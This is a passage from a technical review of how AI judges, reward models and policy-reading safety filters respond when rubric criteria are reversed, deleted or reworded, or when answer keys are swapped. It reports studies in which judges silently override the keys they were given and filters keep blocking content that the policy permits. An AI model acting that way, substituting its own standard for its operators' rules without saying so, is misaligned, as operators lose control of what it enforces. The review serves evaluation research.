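Qwen's base accuracy rose from 78.3% to 86.3%, its sensitivity from 74.0% to 84.9% and its invariance from 89.6% to 92.7%. It got 67.0% of families entirely right, up from 49.8%. It also stopped favoring the first biography, choosing it 51% of the time instead of 61%.

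With the stricter prompt, Llama's base accuracy fell from 72.7% to 57.7%, and the share of families it got entirely right fell from 21.7% to 13.2%. Sensitivity fell slightly and invariance fell by about 10 points. Llama chose the first biography 99.44% of the time, so what the rubric rewarded made almost no difference to its choice in any single run. Uyar doesn't explain why the stricter wording had this effect, and it is hard to guess from one such prompt and two judges.

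These results also show a weakness in one of Uyar's measures, the gap between base accuracy and the share of families entirely right. The gap can shrink because base accuracy falls. Under the stricter prompt, Llama's gap on BioRubric shrank from 51.0 to 44.5 points even though both base accuracy and the share fell. On QA-Key its gap shrank from 2.8 to 0.5 points, mostly because base accuracy dropped from 100% to 98%. A developer testing a new prompt should check the share of families entirely right before the gap.

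### Reward models that read a written principle

Most reward models learn a single fixed preference from their training data, but some also take a principle as input. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a function of the principle, the prompt and the response. Its benchmark tests models on 50 principles, using 1,002 rankings that language models produced and people checked. It measures whether a model can rank responses under a principle it hasn't seen before, but doesn't require the model to reverse a preference.

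A model can do well on a test of principle-following without reading the principles. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrincipleBench, a set of 487 response pairs in which one response fulfils a principle, such as clarity or freedom from repetition, and the other doesn't. The paper's model that reads the principle was right on 91.6% of pairs. A conventional reward model trained on the same prompts and responses, but not the principles, was right on 89.5%. All the principles describe good qualities, so the response that fulfils the principle is nearly always the better one overall. If every principle were reversed, the conventional model would make the same choices and score about 10%, and the results would show which model was using the principle.

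Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested a reversal in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They added an instruction saying that they were looking for bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. They then measured how often each model still preferred the response that people had preferred on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of chatbot answers. Every model in the table scored the two responses separately. The last column shows roughly what a complete reversal would produce, calculated as 100% minus the first column.

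| Model | No criterion | Reversed criterion | Complete reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B, a reward model | 77.1% | 71.9% | 22.9% |
| Mistral RM 7B, a reward model | 77.6% | 64.8% | 22.4% |
| The same model after training on paired criteria | 77.2% | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.8% | 35.2% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 39.3% | 28.0% |

UltraRM kept rewarding good responses almost as if it hadn't been given the instruction. The two large general-purpose models moved most of the way toward a full reversal. If a model is equally likely to reverse its preference on any pair, GPT-4 Turbo's figures imply that it did so on about 74% of pairs, and UltraRM's imply about 10%. This test avoids the problem of contraries because ranking from worst to best is the exact opposite of ranking from best to worst.

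The same models did much better on another test by Pitis and colleagues, in which two ordinary criteria favor different responses. In one example, two essay openings argue that pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion is the use of nutritional and historical facts, the other is a focus on economic impact, and each opening fits one of them. UltraRM chose correctly 87.6% of the time, GPT-4 Turbo 90.1%, and the researchers' own model, which was trained on such pairs, 98.5%. Without the criterion, all three were close to 50%.

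A model can probably solve many of these pairs by picking the response that shares words or topics with the criterion. That shortcut doesn't work for "give poor responses higher ratings", which may be why UltraRM did so well on one test and so badly on the other. A developer who wants to know whether a reward model can penalize something it normally rewards should therefore test that directly.

### Stronger judges

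No published study appears to have reversed the meaning of criteria for a judge or reward model released in 2026. In one of the nearest tests, *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the criteria the same but reversed the number scale for GPT-5.4 and other judges, so that 1 became the best score. In another, Weng and colleagues replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one for several judges, including GPT-5.4-mini. This changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe.

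*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models that can read images, including GPT-5 and o4-mini, by replacing one criterion with another. Each item has a question about an image and two responses, and people judged which response was better on each of several criteria. In 782 cases, people preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on a second criterion. A model resolves such a conflict if its choices match theirs on both criteria. A model that always chooses the same response would resolve none, and one that guesses would resolve 25%.

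On open-ended questions, o4-mini resolved 43% of conflicts, GPT-5 39% and the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B 17%. On reasoning problems, the same models resolved 66%, 57% and 26%. These rates would probably be higher on ordinary pairs, because Xiong and colleagues selected for hard items by discarding any pair on which three strong models agreed about which response was better overall.

On open-ended tasks, GPT-5 resolved fewer conflicts between criteria than the difficulty of the individual criteria would predict. It was right on 68.5% of individual criteria, so it would resolve about 0.685² = 47% of conflicts if its errors on the two criteria in a conflict were unrelated. It resolved 39%. The most likely reason is that a general preference for one response affects its judgment on both criteria. Part of the difference could also arise because the 68.5% includes criteria that don't conflict, where such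 a preference does no harm. On reasoning problems, o4-mini's results show no sign of this effect. It was right on 80.9% of criteria, which predicts that it would resolve 65% of conflicts, and it resolved 66%.

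## Does a judge follow a criterion that contradicts what it knows?

A judge that grades factual answers usually receives a reference answer, or key, as its criterion. If a tester replaces the key with a false one, the judge has to call a false statement correct to follow it. Reversing a rubric item or changing its weight doesn't usually require this. The test shows whether the judge goes by the key or by what it learned in training.

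### Swapping the answer key

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, ran this test on thirteen judges with questions from four public datasets. For each question they kept the original key, added a false one, and had GPT-4o write a candidate answer to match each. For a question about what makes up Iceland, the original key is "volcanoes" and the false one is "glaciers". Pairing each key with each candidate answer gives four combinations.

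| Key | Candidate answer | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | Iceland is a series of volcanoes | Correct |
| Volcanoes | Iceland is a series of glaciers | Incorrect |
| Glaciers | Iceland is a series of volcanoes | Incorrect |
| Glaciers | Iceland is a series of glaciers | Correct |

The right verdict depends only on whether the candidate matches the key, so the judge doesn't need to know anything about Iceland. Lee and colleagues measure

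accuracy gap = accuracy with the original key − accuracy with the swapped key

where each accuracy is the average over two pairings. A judge that follows whatever key it gets has a gap near zero.

The researchers made the false keys in two main ways. A random swap uses the answer to another question in the same dataset, matched by type where possible. For example, Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* becomes Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a mistake that a person might make, and the researchers kept it only if none of the thirteen judges believed it.

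The largest gaps came from random swaps on SciQ, a set of school science questions. The last two columns of the table cover only the runs with the false key. A judge that follows the key would show 100% in the first of these columns and 0% in the second.

| Judge | Accuracy, original key | Accuracy, swapped key | Accepts the false answer that matches the key | Accepts the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
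| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |

(The two published halves for the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B average 84.5%, slightly less than the published total.)

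GPT-4o scored 50% because it rejected about 86% of the answers that matched the false key and about 86% of the true ones. It wasn't guessing, but acted as if an answer had to agree with both the key and its own knowledge. The small reasoning model scored a little above 50% for the opposite reason, because it usually accepted an answer that agreed with either. A judge that ignored the key and judged only by the truth would score 0%. Llama-3.3-70B partly behaved this way, accepting the true answer almost twice as often as the one that matched its key.

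Plausible swaps produced much smaller gaps than random ones. On SciQ, GPT-4o's gap fell from 48.7 points to 22.0 and Llama-3.3-70B's from 59.8 to 13.2. Lee and colleagues suggest that random swaps conflict more strongly with what the judge knows. A judge might also reasonably infer from a random swap that the answer key contains an error, because many science answers aren't people, places or dates, and a random replacement is often the wrong kind of thing. Plausible swaps are therefore better evidence about conflicts with knowledge, and most judges had their largest gap on SciQ with those swaps too.

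The format of the verdict probably also matters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handled Uyar's swapped answer keys almost perfectly when it only had to choose between two answers. Here it had to declare a false answer correct, and its accuracy fell from 92.2% to 44.2% on SciQ's random swaps. The questions also differ, and on PopQA, which consists largely of "who" questions, the same judge's gap was only 2.5 points for plausible swaps.

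### Is the judge's knowledge the cause?

Lee and colleagues had each judge answer the questions itself. Where its answer differed from the original key, they used the judge's answer as the new key. With this new key, the gap nearly vanished. Judges can evidently grade against a replaced key, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the failures come from conflict with what the judge believes.

This control is a little odd, though, because on these questions the original key contradicts the judge. If any contradiction made a judge disregard its key, accuracy should have been lower with the original key, and the gap clearly negative. A gap near zero means the judges applied both keys about equally well.

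This probably happened because the judges weren't very sure of their answers to these questions, or because the two answers were close. One question asks for a word that means separation of church and state. The original key is "separationism" and GPT-4o answered "secularism", but someone who gave the second answer could easily accept the first. So the control rules out the replacement itself as the cause, but it also suggests that a judge overrides a key only when it is confident that the key is wrong.

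Two other results fit that reading. For questions about people, the researchers used names with very many or very few Wikipedia page views as the false key. Every judge had a larger gap with the famous names. A judge with a lot of information about Dwayne Johnson can rule him out as the actor who played the Elephant Man, but it may have no information that rules out an obscure name. The gap was also smaller on questions whose answers change quickly than on questions about permanent facts. Both results agree with the control, but they are correlations, and the kinds of question may differ in other ways.

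### Size, reasoning and prompts

Lee and colleagues write that more capable models are no less vulnerable. Their figures support this only where "more capable" means larger, at least among models that answer without reasoning first. On SciQ's random swaps, the gap for Qwen-2.5 models grew from 42.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 49.3 at 32 billion and 57.6 at 72 billion. The gap for Llama-3.1 models shrank slightly with size, from 48.0 to 41.1.

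The claim doesn't hold for GPT-5, whose largest gap on any dataset was 2.8 points. (Lee and colleagues don't report rerun disagreement, so some of that gap may be noise.) It also doesn't fit the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B, which had a gap of 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. The 4-billion-parameter model still had a gap of 40.0 points with reasoning. In these results, the problem was severe in most judges from 2024 and 2025 but nearly absent in GPT-5 on this kind of question.

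Telling a judge to reason is different from using a model trained to reason. The researchers tried several prompts on GPT-4o and found the following gaps on SciQ.

| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Told to use only the key, even if it differs from its own knowledge | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Shown worked examples with swapped keys | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Told to reason before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 |
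| The same, with a majority vote over several runs | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The explicit instruction helped most with random swaps, but it left a 34-point gap even though its ban on outside knowledge is written in capital letters. The worked examples didn't help.

Reasoning helped with plausible swaps but hurt with random ones on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, PopQA, it reduced the gap for random swaps from 27.1 to 15.7. A gap of 66.2 means GPT-4o's accuracy under the false keys was at most 33.8%, so it accepted at least 32% of the true answers that the key ruled out, compared with 14.5% under the standard prompt. Writing out its reasons apparently let it recall the right answer and then grade by it. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases where reasoning had turned a right verdict wrong, and in all of them the judge appealed to its own knowledge. In the Mowgli case, it wrote that the key was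 incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan.

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between prompted and trained reasoning in physics marking. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, they had five newer judges mark 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions with no solution, the official solution, or a solution with a deliberate error, such as a flipped sign or a number ten times too large. They measured each judge's error as the average difference from the human mark, as a fraction of the marks available. The false solutions raised DeepSeek-V3.2's error from 0.185 with no solution to 0.369. When the same model was told to reason step by step, its error rose somewhat less, from 0.108 to 0.253. The error of DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason, rose from 0.103 to 0.391, so it relied more on the false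 solutions. Both studies are consistent with the idea that prompted reasoning can reduce a judge's reliance on a false key while trained reasoning increases it, though neither tested many models.

On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, the five judges (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1) withheld on average 4% to 12% of the marks when they weren't given a false solution, and 29% to 60% when they were. A judge that followed the false solution completely would have withheld nearly all the marks. But the prompt also told the judges to credit a clearly correct alternative method, and on questions worth several marks a strict marker could still give credit for sound working. These figures can't be compared directly with GPT-5's near-perfect score on simple facts.

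### Should a judge follow a wrong key?

Yeadon and colleagues count it as a failure when a judge defers to the false solution. In five cases, all five judges gave zero to a fully correct answer because it didn't match that solution. The researchers call this a critical vulnerability, but Lee and colleagues would have counted those verdicts as passes.

The case for resisting a false key is that real keys contain errors, and a judge that follows them repeats those errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a contract-review system in which a software bug had inverted some labels. For example, an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses was labelled compliant. The AI agent under evaluation correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked the agent wrong. Such errors can last for years because benchmark makers rarely revise labels after release and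 often copy them into new benchmarks, as Land (2026) points out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*.

Answer keys can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that a dataset's labels marked wrong but that annotators judged factually correct. Judges that saw only the reference answers gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, and judges that saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

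Lee and colleagues reply that a judge's role in this kind of grading is to assess the answer against the key it was given, even if the judge would have answered differently. This makes sense because the key may be newer than the judge's training data, and sometimes it is false on purpose. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers trained models on documents containing invented facts, such as that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban they in fact rejected. A judge then graded whether each model's answers fit the false belief or the true one. The measurement would have been invalid if the judge had graded the answers on whether they were true.

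A judge that disagrees with an answer key may itself be wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked at cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models tested chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. An automated checker with access to sources examined 998 of these questions and found the key right in 65.4% and wrong in 23.8%. Using the models' shared answer instead of the key would therefore have replaced almost three correct keys for every wrong one. Stronger models may do better, but someone reading the scores would still not know which keys the judge had followed.

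It seems better for the judge to apply the key and report the conflict. A person checking those 998 questions would have found 238 wrong keys, about one in four. Human graders already work this way. Under Pearson Edexcel's *General Marking Guidance*, examiners award marks according to the mark scheme and must consult their team leader when they are unsure how it applies. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), graders of mathematical proofs could mark a problem or its reference solution as malformed, which removed it from the dataset.

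The judges in the swapped-key test had no such option. Their prompt allowed only "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so a judge that noticed a false key could only follow it or override it. A fourth verdict would be easy to add, but judges might not use it. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4, documents that contradicted facts the models demonstrably knew. Only about a third of the answers mentioned the conflict, and some models noticed it in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. Those models were answering questions, but *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports related behavior in judges. Even when they could return a verdict of "conflicting" on mixed evidence, they often wrote down the evidence on both sides and then ruled for one. A tester should therefore measure how often a judge reports false keys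 and how often it wrongly reports sound ones.

Whether a judge should follow the answer key or its own knowledge depends on what the verdict is for. Strict adherence to the key suits exams with a fixed mark scheme, tests of implanted beliefs, and any comparison in which every system must be graded by the same standard. For fact-checking or medical advice, the user wants to know whether the answer is true, and the key is only one piece of evidence, so the judge should have access to other sources and be allowed to disagree with the key. The judge's instructions can also specify what to do. *BenGER* uses the model solution as the reference but instructs the judge to give comparable points to other legal solutions that are defensible and well argued.

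In training, both obeying and silently overriding a false key cause trouble. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that, under a simple model of a judge's errors, the training signal is proportional to

J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

If "right" means matching the key, GPT-4o's J on SciQ's random swaps is 0.140 − 0.145, or about zero, so its rewards would teach a model nothing about the key. Llama-3.3-70B's J is 0.303 − 0.579 = −0.28, so its rewards would train the model away from the key. GPT-5's J is 0.988 − 0.082 = 0.91, so its rewards would teach the key's answer well, whether that answer is a new fact or a mistake. A developer who can't check every key would do best to leave out the questions on which the judge reports a conflict until someone has checked them.

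## What happens when a criterion is removed?

When a criterion is deleted, the judge should stop considering whatever it covered. Unlike reversing a criterion or replacing an answer key, deletion gives the judge no new instruction to follow. It is the easiest edit to make because nobody has to write new text, but the result is harder to interpret, since a verdict can stay the same even if the judge follows its criteria perfectly.

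### When a deletion should change the verdict

Suppose an online shop uses a safety filter to check that its chatbot's replies don't promise refunds, reveal a customer's address or recommend competitors. One reply promises a refund and recommends a competitor, so the filter should block it. If the shop deletes the refund rule, the filter should still block the reply because it recommends a competitor. Deleting only the address rule should also change nothing, since the reply didn't break that rule. The reply becomes acceptable only if the shop deletes both the refund rule and the competitor rule.

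In general, let V be the set of rules that a reply breaks and D the set that the tester deletes. For a reply that breaks at least one rule, the right verdict changes only if

V ⊆ D

meaning that the tester has deleted every rule the reply breaks. A tester who deletes one rule at a time from replies that break several would never see a perfect filter change its verdict. The tester also needs a complete list of broken rules. If the annotators noticed the refund but missed the competitor, a perfect filter would seem to have ignored the deletion.

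Removing an item from a scored rubric lowers the maximum score, so the tester has to decide whether the pass mark is a fixed number of points or a percentage. A response that earns 65 of 100 points fails if the pass mark is 70. Removing a 10-point item on which it earned no points leaves it with 65 of 90. It still fails if the pass mark stays at 70 points, but it passes if the mark is 70%, because 65/90 is about 72%.

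Deleting one criterion can also change the verdicts on the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared judging each criterion alone with judging the whole list in one pass. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of criteria, but all its verdicts matched on only 36% of responses. Rerunning the same prompt changed at most 2% of verdicts, so random variation explains little of the difference. A tester should also delete a criterion that shouldn't matter and use the resulting change in verdicts as a baseline.

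### Deleting only the broken rules

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran a deletion test on safety filters that read a written policy. They used DynaBench, a benchmark that gives each item its own list of rules, about 14 on average and up to 91. For each item labelled unsafe, they deleted every rule the item broke and kept the rest, so the correct verdict became "safe".

Li and colleagues report that after a criterion was removed, the verdict correctly changed to "safe" in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, and in 82% for its reasoning version. For DynaGuard-8B, a filter trained to apply user-written policies, it did so in only 36%. They conclude that this specialized training weakened the model's ability to reason about a policy. But they did not test the same model before that training, and the comparison also depends on what the percentages count.

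### What the flip rate counts

Li and colleagues describe the flip rate as the fraction of unsafe items whose verdict correctly flips to safe. Simply counting "safe" verdicts after the deletion would also include items the filter had called safe all along, so a filter that calls everything safe would score 100%.

This matters because the filters missed many violations even with the full policy. Their F1 scores were 26.9%, 55.1% and 56.6%. F1 is a measure of how well a filter detects violations:

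F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the share of all items that are violations the filter caught, FP is the share that are false alarms and FN is the share that are missed violations. FP and FN together make up all the errors, or 1 − accuracy, so

TP = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

The same F1 scores appear, with accuracies, in the paper's results on an altered version of DynaBench. The third column below follows from them.

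| Filter | F1 | Accuracy | Caught violations, as a share of all items | Reported flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | 63.1% | 6.8% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 55.1% | 65.0% | 21.5% | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6% | 71.8% | 18.4% | 36% |

The reasoning version caught violations in 21.5% of the items, so at least that many contain violations. With all the rules in place, Qwen3-4B caught violations in 6.8% of the items, so it called at least 68% of the violations safe (1 − 6.8/21.5).

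If the flip rate counts every unsafe item that ended up with a "safe" verdict, Qwen3-4B could have scored 64% without changing any verdict from unsafe to safe. If it counts only items that the filter first called unsafe, the 64% reflects real changes in verdict, but it comes from about 7 of every 100 items. The 64% can't be the share of all violations on which the verdict changed, because Qwen3-4B initially flagged at most 32% of them.

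The result for the reasoning version is more robust. Qwen3-4B caught violations in 6.8% of the items and made errors on 37%, so even if every error was a missed violation, violations make up at most 44% of the items. The reasoning version therefore caught at least 49% of violations. Even if its 82% includes every violation it had missed, it changed its verdict on at least 63% of those it had caught.

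DynaGuard-8B does badly whether its 36% flip rate covers only the violations it had caught or all of them. If it covers all of them, it may include violations the model had already called safe. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, found that the model caught 68.9% of violations on DynaBench, so it called about 31% safe. If it missed as many here and those verdicts stayed the same, as few as 5 of the 36 percentage points could be real flips, or 7% of the violations it had caught.

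The paper therefore supports the conclusion that the reasoning model usually changed its verdict when the broken rules were removed and that DynaGuard-8B usually didn't. It doesn't show that Qwen3-4B follows deletions better than DynaGuard-8B. To settle that, a tester would have to report how many violations each filter caught under the full policy and how many of those verdicts changed to "safe" after the deletion.

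### Removing every rule, or only shuffling them

Li and colleagues also removed the whole policy. The filters then classified almost everything as safe, so all three F1 scores fell below 6%, and accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points. The paper measures that drop against the original labels, but "safe" is a reasonable output when there are no rules to apply, so the drop isn't evidence of a fault.

The filters weren't just blocking whatever looked bad. DynaGuard-8B flagged almost nothing without a policy, but when only the rules an item broke were removed, it usually still flagged the item. Perhaps any list of rules prompts it to look for harm, which it then judges by its own standard. Some of the remaining rules may also have been similar enough to cover the same content. Testing it with rules on unrelated subjects would help separate these explanations.

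Shuffling the rules should never change the verdict. On a second benchmark, GuardSet-X, Qwen3-4B gave the same verdict across orderings for 80% of items, its reasoning version for 89% and DynaGuard-8B for 87%. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while the reasoning model's barely changed.

The paper also treats the large standard deviations of these consistency rates as evidence that verdicts flip arbitrarily. But a yes-or-no measure with average p always has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so the standard deviations add no information beyond the rates themselves. For Qwen3-4B's rate of 79.6%, the formula gives 40.3 points, the published figure.

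Shuffling matters for the deletion test because deleting a rule also moves and renumbers the rules after it. Some verdicts may have changed to "safe" for that reason. Li and colleagues didn't delete an unbroken rule as a control, and the shuffling results come from a different benchmark, so they can't simply be subtracted from the deletion results.

### Training on rule lists that keep changing

Li and colleagues trained their own filter, LPG-4B, on 40,000 examples, aiming never to show it the same list of rules twice. They report no flip rate for it, but they tested it on the altered version of DynaBench, which shuffles the rules for half the items and deletes the broken rules from 30% of the unsafe ones. LPG-4B's accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 71.8% for DynaGuard-8B. That score combines results from shuffled, deleted and unchanged lists, so it doesn't show whether LPG-4B changes its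 verdict when the broken rule is gone.

The varied lists alone may not teach the filter to treat content as safe when the rule it breaks is removed. The list for each unsafe training example always included the broken rule. The filter could learn that the order and selection of rules vary, but no training example showed the same content becoming safe because a rule was missing.

Feng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter filter on examples that pair the same recorded behavior with policies that permit or forbid it. The filter reached 89.3% accuracy on their own test set, compared with 64.1% for DynaGuard-8B, but on DynaBench it scored 71.8% to DynaGuard-8B's 80.1%. They don't report a separate test in which a criterion is deleted.

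### Taking away the detail step by step

An earlier experiment, in *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025), removed the description of a criterion in stages. It used eight datasets in which people had rated texts on a total of 34 criteria. The fullest prompt defined the criterion and described each score. A shorter one gave only the criterion's name, such as "fluency", and a generic prompt asked for a quality score from 1 to 5 without naming any criterion.

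They also scored each text without a prompt, using perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. Text with low perplexity resembles what the model might have written. A text's perplexity is the same whether people are rating fluency or completeness, so it can't reflect the criterion.

The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and the human ratings, averaged over models, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

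| Criterion | Full rubric | Name only | Generic prompt | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Completeness | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Readability | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Harmlessness | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Insightfulness | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Naturalness | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Metacognition | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

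For fluency and completeness, mentioning the criterion in the prompt made no difference, and perplexity did better than any prompt. For harmlessness, however, the full rubric nearly doubled the correlation. For insightfulness, naming the criterion helped, but adding the full rubric undid most of the gain.

The correlation of exactly 1 for perplexity on harmlessness is hard to believe. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that it reflects safety training, but a perfect correlation is more typical of a tiny sample, since any two data points give one. The perplexity column also leaves out GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

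GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge, had an average correlation with human ratings of 0.414 with the generic prompt, 0.468 with the criterion's name and 0.469 with the full rubric. The last two figures don't show that it ignored everything in the rubric except the name, because scores can change while their correlation with human ratings stays the same. If two sets of scores each have a correlation of r with the human ratings, their correlation with each other can be as low as 2r² − 1. With r = 0.47, that is −0.56, so the full rubric could in principle have changed most of the scores.

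A study of newer judges shows that this can happen in practice. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, score news summaries from SummEval, one of the eight datasets above. Han and Kim then clarified the parts of the rubric on which the judges disagreed most. The judges' agreement with each other rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while their agreement with experts changed by −0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero. Clarifying the same number of other clauses didn't produce this rise. The rubric's text evidently affected the scores, although agreement with experts alone didn't show this effect.

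### Newer judges with part of the rubric missing

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) removed parts of the rubric from twelve Taiwanese exam questions. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Lin first deleted the criteria and score levels but kept the official answer. Reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than the judges, went from 0.880 to 0.888, and scores rose by only 1.6% of full marks.

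Lin then deleted the official answer too. Reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. On a mathematics question, whose answer the judges could work out for themselves, the scores still separated good answers from bad ones as well as before. On questions that a judge could check only against the key, the spread of scores shrank to about a third. The official answer had made the criteria redundant, and on the mathematics question the judges could manage without either. (Three of the twelve questions had no official answer, so the second deletion took nothing away from them.)

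Removing detailed criteria sometimes changes how AI judges score. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) tested three judges, including GPT-5.4 Pro, on essays from the Thai bar exam. Withholding the grading regulation lowered the judges' agreement with each other from 0.77 to 0.57, even though they still had the official answer. Withholding the official answer instead lowered it to 0.47. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), replacing a detailed essay rubric with a generic one lowered Llama 4's agreement score on one task from 0.638 to 0.561.

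Removing criteria one at a time is informative only with enough cases. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, did this with a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, that read 62 records of customer service agents at work and decided whether each agent had succeeded. Three of the five criteria could each be deleted without changing the judge's accuracy. Quinn and colleagues say a fourth, whether the agent fulfilled the request, clearly drives the judge's ability to catch failures. But deleting it only raised the number of failures the judge passed from 6 to 7 out of 52.

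### Three reasons for an unchanged verdict

If deleting a criterion was expected to change a verdict but didn't, the judge may have ignored the criterion all along. If another criterion covers the same point, though, the verdict should stay the same. The judge may also apply the same standard by default, in which case it may well read and follow its instructions but doesn't need this one.

Two further tests can separate these explanations. The tester deletes every criterion that covers the point, and in a separate run reverses them all.

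| Explanation | Verdict after deleting all criteria on the point | Verdict after reversing them |
|---|---|---|
| The judge ignored the criterion | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| The criterion was redundant | Changes | Changes |
| The judge applies it unasked | Stays the same | Changes |

GPT-4 Turbo seems to fit the last row for general quality. Its agreement with people fell only slightly when the prompt named no criterion, but when Pitis and colleagues told it to prefer bad responses, its judgments moved most of the way toward a full reversal. The two results come from different tasks and prompts, so the match is only suggestive.

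A judge with a strong default can also keep applying it after a criterion is reversed, which makes it look as if the judge ignored the criterion. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) found that image filters did well under conventional policies, but several had close to zero accuracy under highly counterintuitive ones. One filter marked a museum's firearms exhibit as unsafe under a policy that explicitly allowed historical displays. Newer general-purpose models have similar trouble. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave credit only when a model judged the same image correctly under both a policy that allows it and one that blocks it. GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8.

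Judges also apply their own standards when the rubric tells them not to choose a winner. Pan and colleagues told six open models to withhold a verdict when each response was better on a different criterion. Without reasoning, the models handled every clear case correctly but still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, often by counting which response met more criteria.

The remedy depends on the explanation. Suppose the shop decides to offer refunds and deletes its refund rule, but the filter keeps blocking replies that promise refunds. If another rule still forbids financial commitments, the shop has to change that rule too. If the filter blocks refund promises by default, the shop should add a rule that explicitly permits them and test whether the filter follows it.

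## Can a judge tell a changed rule from one that is only reworded or renumbered?

Reversing or deleting rules can't reveal whether a judge changes its verdict after any edit, so a tester also has to reword or renumber the same rules and compare how the judge responds to each kind of edit.

### Rewriting a safety policy

Weng and colleagues did this with judges that read a written safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". The policy listed six kinds of unsafe behavior, such as helping with fraud or sharing a user's data without authorization. A language model rewrote the policy in five ways, and three annotators certified that the first three in the table kept its meaning. The examples start from the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization."

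| Edit | Example | Should verdicts change? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | "Private information must not be shared by the agent unless authorization has been verified." | No |
| Vocabulary | "Must not" becomes "is prohibited from" | No |
| Exception moved to the front | Sharing is acceptable with verified authorization; otherwise it is a violation | No |
| Weaker force | "Must not" becomes "should avoid" | Perhaps, toward "safe" |
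| Safe behavior first | An agent that verifies authorization acts appropriately; one that doesn't is unsafe | Perhaps, toward "safe" |
| Strict policy replaced by a lenient one | "Any" sharing becomes sharing that causes "significant harm" | Often, but only toward "safe" |

The records came from two public collections, ASSEBench and R-Judge. GPT-5.4-mini judged 500 records and the other judges each judged 200 to 245. Each judge went through its records three times with the original policy and once with each rewrite. Every judge used 200 ASSEBench records for the strict and lenient policies. Four of the judges were small, cheap models of the kind companies use for bulk checking, and the fifth, GPT-5.6-sol, was the flagship of its family.

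The middle columns of the next table show excess flip rates in percentage points, and the last column shows the plain flip rate.

| Judge | Rerun disagreement | Syntax | Vocabulary | Exception moved | All three | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
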